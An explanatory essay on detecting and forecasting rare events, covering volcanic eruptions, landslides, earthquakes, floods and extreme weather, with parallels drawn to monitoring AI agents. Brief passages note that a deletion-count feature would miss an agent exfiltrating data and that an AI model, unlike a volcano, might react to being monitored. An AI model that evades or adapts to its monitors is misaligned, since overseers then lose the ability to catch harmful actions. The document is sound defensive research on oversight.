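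Ding and colleagues also used likelihood, but computed it on features from an image classifier instead of on pixels. A diffusion model (another kind of generative model) trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave higher likelihood to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Training one on the features reversed this and made likelihood a useful score. With the best of their pretrained networks, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.932 over four foreign datasets, while the plain nearest-neighbour score reached 0.931 on the same features. Both fell below 0.67 with the worst network, so the choice of features mattered far more than the choice between these two methods.

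Features that suit one danger may not suit another. When Li and colleagues selected the 32 directions that best exposed one set of foreign images, they detected that set better but two other sets much worse. An operator worried about unauthorised deletions can add a feature that counts the rows an agent deleted beyond those the user mentioned, which will make an ordinary-looking command stand out. But this feature won't help detect an agent that copies the rows and sends them elsewhere.

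## Searching for precursors of eruptions, landslides and earthquakes

Volcanologists and seismologists also have to choose features for detecting a danger with very few past events to guide them. Their sensors record continuously, but most volcanoes erupt rarely, and many faults have not ruptured since seismometers came into use. For *Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2025) collected seismic records from 24 volcanoes, 11 of which had only one recorded eruption. At Whakaari, an island volcano in New Zealand, one seismic station supplied about 465,000 ten-minute readings between January 2011 and November 2019, a period in which the volcano erupted six times.

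Six eruptions is a small sample, but eruptions were still far more common than the AI incidents discussed so far. A random 48-hour period from those years has a 0.37% chance of containing an eruption, about 3,700 times the operator's base rate of one in a million runs. A volcano observatory can therefore tolerate a false positive rate that would overwhelm an AI company's reviewers. A volcano also can't react to being monitored, whereas an AI model might.

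Researchers in these fields look for precursors, signals that come before most events and are much less common at other times. Many candidates do not come before most events. An anomalous change in the rate of earthquakes, for example, preceded only 30% of 20 eruptions at eight Alaskan volcanoes. It is harder to check whether a signal is much less common at other times, because this takes long records of quiet periods as well as several eruptions.

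### Ground deformation seen from space

Rising magma can make the ground above it swell, and radar satellites can measure this using interferometric synthetic aperture radar (InSAR). The satellite sends radar waves to the same place on two passes, and software compares the phase of the returning waves. Any movement of the ground towards or away from the satellite shifts the phase. The resulting image, an interferogram, shows the movement as a pattern of bands. Water vapour in the atmosphere also delays the waves and can produce similar bands.

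Satellites produce many interferograms of quiet volcanoes and few of deforming ones, which suits anomaly detection. Popescu, Anantrasirichai and Biggs (2024), in *Anomaly Detection for the Identification of Volcanic Unrest in Satellite Imagery*, adapted a method called Patch Distribution Modeling (PaDiM), which applies the Mahalanobis distance to features from a neural network. It works as follows:

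1. Fill the gaps in each interferogram, correct it for the weather and cut it into overlapping patches.
2. Pass the patches through a network that somebody else has already trained on everyday photographs, and collect features from three of its layers.
3. Fit Gaussian distributions to the features of past images of the same volcano.
4. Score a new image by its distance from those distributions, and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold that 95% of the training images stay below.

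The researchers also gave the three layers weights of 0, 1 and 5, because the first layer mostly picks up atmospheric noise. For volcanoes that deformed, the training data ended six months before the deformation began. The table gives the AUROC at four volcanoes, with a supervised classifier for comparison.

| Detector | Taal | Agung | Casiri | Lamongan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM, plain Mahalanobis distance | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
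| PaDiM, weighted Mahalanobis distance | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Supervised classifier | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

Taal, in the Philippines, deformed so strongly around its January 2020 eruption that every detector did well. At Casiri, in Peru, the deformation covered a small area, and the plain version's AUROC of 0.32 means that deforming images usually scored as more normal than quiet ones. Adding the weights more than doubled the AUROC. However, the researchers chose the weights empirically and there were only four deforming volcanoes to judge by, so some of the gain may be luck.

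Results at a fixed threshold look less impressive than the AUROC. At Lamongan, in Indonesia, the supervised classifier flagged none of the deforming images. The anomaly detector flagged 22 images, of which 3 showed real deformation, 7 contained processing errors and 12 were other false alarms. Its precision was therefore 14%, although its AUROC was about 0.96. The detector is still useful to an observatory because an expert can check 22 images quickly. The processing errors were unusual but not dangerous, though the software's maintainers would want to know about them.

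Bountos, Papoutsis and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised Contrastive Learning for Volcanic Unrest Detection*, combined unlabelled images with a modest number of labels. They first trained a network on 7,536 interferogram patches without using any labels. For each patch, the training program made two distorted copies by flipping, blurring, stretching or adding noise. It then rewarded the network for giving the two copies similar representations, z_i and z_j, and giving copies of other patches different ones:

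$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\text{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau}}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction), and τ is a constant set to 0.5. A network can do well at this task only if it learns which aspects of an interferogram survive distortion. The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple linear classifier on its output, using labels for the same patches, only 150 of which showed deformation.

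They compared this network with one of the same design that had learned only from everyday photographs. On 64 new patches from the same source as the training data, the two had similar accuracy, at 85% and 82%. On 769 patches from a different source, processed differently, the first network's accuracy was 91% and the second's was 63%. The first found 86% of the deforming patches in that set, and the second found only 31%. Both classifiers were trained on the same labels, so the improvement came from the unlabelled radar images.

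The better network wrongly flagged 8 of 32 quiet patches in the first test set and 10 of 365 in the second. If 2% of images show deformation, as in the training data, those rates give a precision of about 7% for the first set and 39% for the second. Even 150 labelled examples are fifty times as many as the operator's three.

Even a perfect deformation detector would not forecast eruptions. Ardid and colleagues point out that nearly half of the volcanoes where satellites have detected deformation did not go on to erupt.

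### Mapping landslides without labels

Researchers have also applied anomaly detection to landslides, though mainly to map damage that has already happened. This is easier than forecasting because the landslide is visible in satellite images. *Large-Scale Landslides Detection from Satellite Images with Incomplete Labels* (Kimura, 2019) trains a network to remove random noise from these images. When the network processes an image of a landslide, it tends to remove the landslide too, so a large difference between input and output marks the damaged area. This difference is the reconstruction error described earlier, except that the network is trained to remove noise instead of to compress images.

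Kimura measured success by intersection over union, which is the area that both the detector and the expert mark as landslide, divided by the area that either of them marks. The anomaly detector averaged 0.71 and a supervised model 0.81. These averages normally include a second score for undamaged ground, which raises the averages of weak detectors. Where landslides cover 5% of an image, a map that marks no landslides would score 0 for landslides and 0.95 for the rest, for an average of 0.475. The method also relied on some label information, because Kimura kept training images in which landslides covered less than half the area, and selecting them requires knowing roughly where the landslides are.

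A site's history can help separate dangerous changes from routine ones. In *AnomalyCD*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gathered satellite images of 80 disasters, including 17 landslides, with several earlier images of each site. Their detector marks everything that changed between the last two images, then discards the kinds of change already seen in the older ones. It therefore ignores ships coming and going in a harbour but flags a collapsed bridge. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 56 out of 100, around 13 points better than conventional change detectors. The detector may also flag a harmless change that is new to the site, such as a new car park.

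### Forecasting eruptions at Whakaari

The eruption of Whakaari on 9 December 2019 killed 22 people visiting the island. A week earlier, scientists monitoring the volcano had estimated an 8–14% chance of an eruption in the following four weeks. In *Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions*, Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues (2020) asked whether software could have given a more specific warning using data from a single seismic station.

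The researchers cut nine years of data into overlapping 48-hour windows and computed 706 features of each, such as its average shaking and the strength of oscillations that repeat every four hours. They labelled a window 1 if an eruption followed within 48 hours and 0 otherwise, and used a statistical test to select the features whose values differed between the two groups. They then trained 100 decision trees, each on all the pre-eruption windows and a different random sample of the others. The system issues an alert when at least 80 trees predict an eruption, and ends it once the number has stayed below 80 for 48 hours.

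With hundreds of features and only five eruptive periods, some features will match the eruptions by chance. The researchers therefore left out each eruptive period in turn, selected features and trained the system again on the rest, and tested it on the period left out. The system anticipated five of the seven eruptions, in four of the five periods. It would have given 17 hours' warning of the 2019 eruption.

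To do this, the system issued 58 alerts, which covered 8.5% of the nine years, or about a month each year. Only five of the alerts contained an eruption, so the chance that any given alert contained one was 8.6%. Raising the threshold to 93 trees reduced the number of alerts to 26 and the time they covered to 2.5%, but the system then missed one more eruption.

The system missed the April 2016 eruption, which seems to have been a pure steam explosion, without the fresh input of hot fluids from below that preceded the others. Dempsey and colleagues acknowledge that such a system anticipates only eruptions whose precursors resemble those in its training data. They also ran a stricter test in which the system could learn only from earlier eruptions, as it would have had to in practice. It anticipated the eruptions of October 2013 and December 2019 but, when trained on the 2012 eruption alone,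 missed the one in August 2013.

The researchers then ran the system live from February 2020 to August 2021. It raised three alarms, all false, after the station was shaken by earthquakes elsewhere, some of them 900 km away. The volcano didn't erupt, so the test couldn't measure recall.

They responded by filtering out distant earthquakes, rescaling the inputs and retraining the system after each eruption. On past data up to November 2019, the new version caught five of six eruptions, with warnings in effect 3.8% of the time. The chance of an eruption within 48 hours was 8.1% during a warning and 0.064% otherwise. The new version would also have avoided all three false alarms, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had designed the filter with those alarms in mind. Some volcanologists argue that any change to such a forecaster should restart its live testing, which at Whakaari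 could mean waiting years for the next eruption.

### Borrowing eruptions from other volcanoes

One way around the shortage is to learn from eruptions at other volcanoes. Ardid and colleagues trained similar forecasters on 41 eruptions at 24 volcanoes and tested each on volcanoes absent from its training data. Models trained on only one or two volcanoes had AUROCs between 0.35 and 0.65, so some were worse than guessing. Performance improved as the researchers added volcanoes, then levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.8 with roughly eight to twelve volcanoes.

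Three volcanoes had enough eruptions for the general forecasters to be compared with forecasters trained on each volcano alone. A simple measure of how strongly the ground was shaking served as a second baseline.

| Volcano | Trained on other volcanoes | Trained on the same volcano | Strength of shaking alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whakaari | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Bezymianny | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
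| Copahue | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The general forecaster's output also rose before the 2016 Whakaari eruption that the earlier system had missed. But it was ambiguous before the first phase of Eyjafjallajökull's 2010 eruption in Iceland, and at Copahue it stayed high between eruptions when it should have fallen. The researchers consider it premature to call the models good enough for operational use, which seems right given how rare eruptions are.

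A signal that appears before several eruptions might still be a coincidence. *Seismic precursors to the Whakaari 2019 phreatic eruption are transferable* describes a good way to check this. The researchers used the signal before one eruption as a template and tested whether it matched the periods before other eruptions better than it matched the rest of the record. They then repeated the test with templates from randomly chosen quiet periods. The eruption templates mostly gave very small p-values (the probability of a match at least that good by chance), while the p-values from quiet templates were spread much more evenly between 0 and 1.

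Forecasting is easier when the same event happens repeatedly in the same place. The summit of Kīlauea in Hawaii collapsed many times during the volcano's 2018 eruption. *Deep Learning Forecasts Caldera Collapse Events at Kilauea Volcano* (2024) reports that a neural network forecast the time of the next collapse with an average error below 1.5 hours during the last day. The network had a long series of similar collapses from one eruption, so the result doesn't show that it could forecast the next eruption.

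### Detecting an earthquake and forecasting one

Detecting an earthquake means recognising seismic waves that have already reached a sensor, whereas forecasting one means estimating its probability before the fault ruptures. Detection works well, even without labels. In *RECOVAR*, Efe, Adigüzel and colleagues (2024) trained several autoencoders separately on the same recordings and measured how closely their internal representations agreed over time. All the autoencoders tend to pick up an earthquake's clear structure in time, so their representations agree much more on earthquakes than on background noise. On two public collections, this measure of agreement reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, close to those of supervised detectors.

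These collections consist mostly of earthquakes, so the researchers also trained the detector on continuous recordings from the Marmara region of Turkey, where only 0.16% of the 30-second windows contained an earthquake. The AUROC on new recordings from the same region fell to 0.70, because the training mostly aligned features of noise. The researchers then used the current version of the detector to score up to 64 batches of 256 windows at each training step, and trained it on only the 256 windows with the highest scores. This raised the AUROC to 0.95.

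An AI operator could not copy this directly. The 64 batches contain 16,384 windows, which at a rate of 0.16% include about 26 earthquakes. At one incident in a million runs, the same number of runs would include 0.016 incidents on average, so almost every selected batch would contain only harmless runs.

Forecasting individual earthquakes from precursors has been much less successful. *Is It Possible to Predict Strong Earthquakes?* (2015) notes that the data often cover few earthquakes and few measurement sites, and that researchers use different techniques to identify anomalies, sometimes in the same signal. This gives them many opportunities to find a pattern by accident. *Remotely sensing stress evolution in elastic media* (2025) reports unusual changes in background seismic noise days before all five of the large earthquakes it examined, but does not claim that these changes are fit for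 operational prediction. Examining five earthquakes after the fact also isn't enough to estimate a false positive rate.

A precursor can also be real on average but useless as an alarm. *Earthquake precursors in the light of peroxy defects theory* (2017) reviews reports that a satellite measured weaker radio waves in the hours before earthquakes. When the original researchers repeated their analysis on 3.5 years of data, the drop shrank to between 2.4 and 3.6 decibels, while the signal's ordinary variation was about 11 decibels. If the 11 decibels is a standard deviation and the variation is normally distributed, a drop of 3 decibels corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58. Averaging over thousands of earthquakes can reveal a difference this small, but it is too weak a signal for deciding whether to evacuate a city.

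### A signal two hours before large earthquakes

In 2023, Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported in *Science* that faults seem to start slipping slowly about two hours before large earthquakes. *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* (Bletery and Nocquet, 2024) explains the method and responds to criticism. Bletery and Nocquet collected 3,026 records from GPS stations, which measure the ground's position every five minutes, for the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more.

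For each earthquake i and station j, they calculated the displacement g_ij that the station would show if the fault were already slipping where the earthquake later began. They multiplied this by the displacement u_ij(t) that the station recorded, using a dot product, which is positive when the two point in similar directions. They divided by the station's noise variance and added everything up:

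$$S(t)=\sum_i\sum_j\frac{u_{ij}(t)\cdot g_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij}^2}$$

If the stations move at random, the terms tend to cancel. The sum instead rose during the last two hours before the earthquakes.

Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard suspected that the two-hour signal came from noise shared by many stations, which can be caused by the atmosphere or by errors in the satellites' assumed orbits. This noise shifts the readings of a whole network in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel across stations. According to Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*, they found no two-hour signal after removing the shared noise, although their analysis has not been peer reviewed.

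Bletery and Nocquet confirmed this result. For 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations, they averaged the movement of stations more than 200 km away and subtracted this shared movement from every record. The signal disappeared, and the shared movement alone produced a similar rise.

They still defend the original interpretation. In one test, they planted an artificial slip signal in real noise from the previous day, and the correction removed it, so a signal that disappears after correction could still have come from real slip. But the result varied with the stretch of noise used, and the correction generally made the planted signal easier to see. They also put the probability that shared noise would produce such a rise just before the earthquakes at well below 1%, and they found that the signal was strongest for slip at the place where the coming earthquake would start.

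The 90 earthquakes also contribute very unequally. The 2010 earthquake in Baja California has about a fifth of the total weight, and the signal is much weaker without the three most heavily weighted earthquakes. By the standard formula for effective sample size (one divided by the sum of the squared weights), the 90 count for about as much as 12 equally weighted earthquakes. Three of the largest contributors are the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, its foreshock and an aftershock, which many of the same stations recorded.

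The evidence doesn't settle whether the slip is real, and Bletery and Nocquet say they have not proved it. Even if it is real, the method could not be used to issue warnings, because it lines up thousands of records by the time of an earthquake that has already happened. The researchers also think such slip can't be detected for individual earthquakes.

### Forecasting rates and testing them in advance

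The most reliable short-term forecasts use no hidden precursor. They rely on the fact that earthquakes trigger other earthquakes. The epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model treats every earthquake as a possible parent of later ones. In its simplest form, the expected rate at time t is

$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t_i<t}K\,10^{\alpha(M_i-M_0)}\,(t-t_i+c)^{-p}$$

The constant μ is the background rate. Each earlier earthquake, with time t_i and magnitude M_i, adds a contribution that is larger the more its magnitude exceeds a minimum M₀, and that fades over time. With typical values of α and p, both near 1, an earthquake one magnitude larger triggers about ten times as many others, and the triggered rate after ten days is about a tenth of the rate after one day. Fuller versions also spread each contribution over the surrounding area.

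Suppose an earthquake triggers an average of 0.05 others at least as large as itself in the following week. Since earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each whole step in magnitude, a magnitude 5 earthquake has about a 0.05% chance of triggering one of magnitude 7 or more. If the area normally has an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more every 200 years, the usual weekly probability is about 0.01%. The magnitude 5 earthquake raises this sixfold, to about 0.06%, so a magnitude 7 earthquake that week is still very unlikely.

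Such probabilities are difficult to check on past data, because modellers know which earthquakes occurred. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international network of researchers, tests forecasts prospectively. Modellers submit a forecast or a finished program before the test period begins and can't adjust it afterwards. Many of these forecasts state how many earthquakes to expect in each cell of a map, and CSEP compares them with the earthquakes that follow. One common measure is the average information gain of model A over model B for N earthquakes:

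$$G=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\lambda_A(j)}{\lambda_B(j)}-\frac{\Lambda_A-\Lambda_B}{N}$$

Here λ(j) is the rate a model forecast for the cell where earthquake j occurred, and Λ is the total number of earthquakes it forecast. The second term keeps a model from scoring well by forecasting high rates everywhere. If both models forecast the same total but A's rate was twice B's in every cell where an earthquake occurred, the gain is ln 2, or about 0.69.

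If model B is just random guessing, an alarm that switches on after every moderate earthquake will beat random guessing easily, because it catches aftershocks. To show that a new precursor adds anything, a researcher has to beat a clustering model such as ETAS.

### Scoring alarms when events are few

Some forecasting methods produce only alarms, not rates. Seismologists often evaluate these with a Molchan diagram, which plots the share of events missed, ν, against the share of time under alarm, τ. A detector that never raises an alarm lies at (0, 1), and one that always does lies at (1, 0). Random alarms fall on average on the line between these points, where ν = 1 − τ. Useful detectors lie below this line, and lowering the alarm threshold moves a detector down and to the right.

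Suppose alarms cover 10% of the time and catch three of five events. This detector lies at (0.1, 0.4), far below the random line at (0.1, 0.9). But five events are so few that luck could have put it there. If each event independently has a 10% chance of falling within a random alarm, the probability of catching at least three is

$$\binom53(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+\binom54(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5\approx0.0086$$

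or about 0.9%. That would be fairly strong evidence if the researcher had tried only this detector.

Now suppose the researcher tried 20 detectors and reported the best. If all 20 are useless and independent, the probability that at least one catches three or more events is

$$1-(1-0.0086)^{20}\approx0.16$$

With 80 such detectors, the chance is about 50%. Researchers can easily try that many without noticing, since each new feature, window length or threshold counts as another attempt. Variants of the same detector are not fully independent, so they raise the chance by less than this calculation implies, but an automated search can try thousands.

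More events make it much easier to tell a working detector from a useless one. A detector that catches 12 of 20 events has the same recall as one that catches three of five. But if alarms cover 10% of the time, a useless detector has only about a 6 in 100 million chance of catching at least 12 of 20. Even with a million independent useless detectors, the chance that at least one would do this well is only about 6%.

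The original Whakaari system's alerts were active 8.5% of the time and caught four of five eruptive periods. Counting periods rather than eruptions makes sense because the three eruptions of October 2013 came within about a week and were hardly independent. Random alerts would have about a 0.024% chance of doing as well, and someone would have to try about 200 useless systems to have a 5% chance of one such success, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But random alerts are a weak baseline, since the strength of shaking alone distinguishes many pre-eruption periods at Whakaari.

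Dempsey and colleagues also built another system to show how misleading such scores can be. They picked two features by hand and set the thresholds using all the eruptions, holding none back for testing. This system raised only 12 alerts, covering 55 days in nine years, and caught six of the seven eruptions. By the formula above, random alerts would have about a one in seven billion chance of matching it. That number is meaningless because the researchers had chosen the features and thresholds to fit those same eruptions. They expected the system to perform very poorly in future.

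An AI operator with three incidents faces the same problem on a larger scale. A detector that flags a random 10% of runs will catch all three incidents one time in a thousand. If the operator tests each of a model's 8,192 activations as a separate detector, flagging the 10% of runs with the highest values, about eight activations should catch all three incidents by chance. At a 1% flag rate, the expected number falls to 0.008, so catching all three would be much more convincing.

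The operator can measure this effect by repeating the entire search, including the choice of features and thresholds, on randomly chosen harmless runs labelled as incidents. If the best detector for these fake incidents often does as well as the best one for the real incidents, the search has found no evidence of a real warning sign. This method accounts for overlap between detectors, but if the three real incidents came from one customer in one week, each set of fake incidents must also come from one customer in one week. Otherwise, a detector that merely recognises the customer will appear to pass the test.

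## Estimating the frequency of events rarer than any on record

An operator also needs to know how often a dangerous behaviour will occur at a scale that nobody has tested. Hydrologists have the same problem when they design a dam or a flood wall. They may need to know the size of a flood that comes once in 1,000 years on average, but have only 50 years of river readings. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, lets them extrapolate from the large floods on record to larger ones.

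### The largest flood in each year

The block maxima method divides the record into equal blocks, usually years, and keeps only the highest flow in each, so 50 years of daily readings yield 50 numbers.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. If the maximum of more and more independent values settles into a stable distribution after suitable rescaling, that distribution belongs to a single family, the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution:

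$$G(z)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

Here G(z) is the probability that the year's highest flow is at most z. The location μ sets the typical size of a yearly maximum, the scale σ sets how much it varies from year to year, and the shape ξ sets how quickly very large floods become rare. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible flood. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and enormous floods remain possible. The case in between, ξ = 0, is the Gumbel distribution:

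$$G(z)=\exp\left\{-e^{-(z-\mu)/\sigma}\right\}$$

The T-year return level is the flow that the river exceeds in any one year with probability 1/T, and T is the return period. Setting G equal to 1 − 1/T and solving for the flow gives

$$z_T=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left\{\left[-\ln\left(1-\tfrac1T\right)\right]^{-\xi}-1\right\}$$

or μ − σ ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)] when ξ is zero. The table applies this to a river with μ = 1,000 and σ = 250 cubic metres per second.

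| Return period | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,450 | 1,560 | 1,710 |
| 100 years | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,890 |
| 1,000 years | 1,940 | 2,730 | 4,730 |

The three 10-year floods differ by less than a fifth, and a 50-year record contains only about five floods that large, so engineers can hardly tell from the record which of the three shapes is right. Yet the largest of the 1,000-year floods is 2.4 times the smallest. If engineers assume ξ = 0 and build a wall for 2,730 cubic metres per second, but ξ is really 0.2, the river will overtop the wall about once in 80 years.

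### Every flood above a threshold

Keeping one value per year wastes data. A year with three severe floods contributes only one of them, and a dry year contributes a flow that was no flood at all. Hydrologists can instead keep every flood peak above a high threshold u and study the excesses, the amounts by which the peaks exceed it. Under the same conditions as before, and for a high enough threshold, the excesses approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

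$$P(X-u>y\mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\tilde\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The shape ξ is the same as in the GEV distribution. When it is zero, the right-hand side becomes an exponential, e^(−y/σ̃). If the river exceeds the threshold λ times a year on average, the T-year return level is

$$z_T=u+\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\xi}\left[(\lambda T)^{\xi}-1\right]$$

or u + σ̃ ln(λT) when ξ is zero. For the river above, suppose that two peaks a year exceed 830 cubic metres per second and that their excesses are exponential with a mean of 250. The 100-year flood is then 830 + 250 ln(200), or about 2,155, which agrees with the 2,150 in the table. The choice of threshold involves a trade-off. If it is too low, ordinary floods distort the fit, and if it is too high, too few floods remain to fit anything.

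An AI operator can use this method to set an alarm threshold when it has too few harmless runs to measure a false positive rate of one in a million directly. Suppose 1% of 100,000 held-out harmless runs score above 10, and their excesses over 10 average 1.5 and look exponential. Reducing 1% to one in a million means dividing it by 10,000, so the threshold should be 10 + 1.5 ln(10,000), or about 23.8. If the excesses have the same mean but ξ is 0.2 rather than 0, that threshold produces about 25 times as many false alarms as intended.

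### What the "100-year flood" assumes

A 100-year flood doesn't arrive on a schedule. Each year has a 1% chance of a flood at least that large, so the chance of at least one in 30 years, the length of many mortgages, is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{30}\approx0.26$$

Over a full 100 years it is 63%, so about a third of centuries have no 100-year flood at all.

This calculation multiplies the yearly probabilities together, which is valid only if each year's flooding is independent of the next. The theory still holds with some dependence if it fades quickly with time. A single storm can keep a river high for several days. Counting each day as a separate flood would make the sample look larger than it is, so hydrologists usually keep only the highest reading from each storm. Dependence that lasts for decades, as in long wet and dry periods, is harder to handle because a 50-year record may cover only one or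 two such periods.

The calculation also assumes that the chance is 1% every year. This assumption, called stationarity, fails in a changing climate. If warming has raised the yearly chance to 2%, the chance of at least one such flood in 30 years is 45%. Counting records is a simple test of stationarity. In a stable climate with independent years, each of n years is equally likely to be the hottest, so the latest has a 1 in n chance of setting a record. After 43 years of data, the next year's chance is 1 in 44, or 2.3%. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the record* that hot records over land now occur several times more often than they would in a stable climate.

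Hydrologists can let μ or σ change over time. They must then estimate more parameters from the same 50 maxima and assume how the trend will continue.

### Can AI weather models forecast unprecedented storms?

Researchers can also estimate return periods by simulation. If a computer model could produce 10,000 years of realistic weather, they could count the storms in it. AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of atmospheric motion, and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional models, so such long simulations are practical. But the count is only useful if a model trained on about 40 years of weather can produce storms stronger than any in those years.

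Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by training the weather model FourCastNet on data without strong storms. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa) from global weather data for 1979 to 2015. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained other models on the full data and on data with a random quarter removed but all the strong storms kept. They tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

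The models trained on strong storms forecast them fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The models trained without them forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these models forecast that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the forecast indicated that it was unreliable. Removing a random quarter of the data did little harm, so the failure came from the missing storms rather than the smaller dataset.

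The usual accuracy scores did not show any of this, because the models with and without strong storms in their training data did about equally well on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms.

When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the models still had some success with Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from similar storms in other oceans. Low-pressure storms outside the tropics, which remained in every training set, didn't help, because different physical processes drive them. A model seems to need examples of the same kind of event at a similar strength, though not necessarily from the same place. The researchers conclude that AI climate simulations may not yield reliable return periods for storms stronger than those in the training data. They tested only one model and one type of extreme weather,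 and they call extending the results to other models speculative.

Later studies disagree about how general the problem is. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For local heat, cold and wind records, the physics-based model was more accurate at almost all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

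Those AI models each gave a single forecast, and Van Velthoven and colleagues argue that this alone would produce such errors. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 °C and, given everything that anyone could know, tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is then 38 °C. On the 16% of such days that break the record, the temperature averages about 41 °C, so even this best possible forecast is about 3 °C too low on average. On days above 42 °C, it is nearly 5 °C too low. Because selecting cases by their outcome can mislead, Zhang and colleagues also compared the models on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and the physics-based model still did better.

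When events are uncertain, a fairer test is whether a model gives a record an appropriate probability. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore compared four AI models that produce many possible forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based equivalent. On weather from 2022, the AI models scored better for heat and cold records at almost every forecast length and margin, though their advantage for wind shrank at larger margins. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for heat and confirms it with measurements from weather stations.

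These results are consistent with the experiment with hidden storms. A temperature that breaks the record in one town may be ordinary in another, so the models' training data may have included similar heat elsewhere, just as FourCastNet learned from storms in other oceans. Cyclones remain difficult even for models that give probabilities. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that one such model predicted storm locations better than ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still tended to underestimate the strongest winds in forecasts up to several days ahead. Sun and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

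### From floods to language models

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied extreme value theory to language models. Their method needs a measurement that varies continuously, like a river's flow, which provides information even in years without a flood. A single answer from a model doesn't provide such a measurement, since it either shows the dangerous behaviour or does not.

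A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a single sampled response to it shows the dangerous behaviour. This probability varies between queries, and may differ a thousandfold even between two queries that have so far produced only refusals.

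The level that one query in n exceeds, written Q_p(n), corresponds to a return level, with queries in place of years:

$$P\big(p\ge Q_p(n)\big)=\frac1n$$

A developer who expects 100,000 queries and has tested 1,000 must estimate Q_p(100,000) from data that reach only to about Q_p(1,000). The method works as follows:

1. Estimate p for each evaluation query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
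3. For the ten highest scores, compute the logarithm of the share of evaluation queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares.
5. Extend the line to the share 1/n and convert the score there back to a probability.

The conversion in the second step stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so that no forecast can exceed 100%. The straight line follows if the largest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution. Far out in a Gumbel tail, the share S(ψ) of queries with scores above ψ declines exponentially, so its logarithm is linear:

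$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

where a is negative. At the score that one query in n exceeds, S equals 1/n. Substituting this gives

$$-\log n=a\,Q_\psi(n)+b$$

and therefore

$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

The last line of the printed derivation has log n − b instead of log n + b. This seems to be a misprint, because log n − b does not follow from the previous line.

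Suppose that one evaluation query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. The scores at these two points are −2.220 and −1.933, so the line through them has a slope a of about −8.0 and an intercept b of about −22.4. For n = 100,000, the line gives a score of about −1.357, or an elicitation probability of about 2%. With the printed sign, the formula would give 99% instead, and it would give 97% for the one-in-100 level, where the probability is 0.0001 by assumption.

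The pattern is easier to see in −log p, which the line makes a power law in n. It falls from 9.21 to 6.91 between the two known levels, a reduction of a quarter for each tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries, n | −log p | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% |

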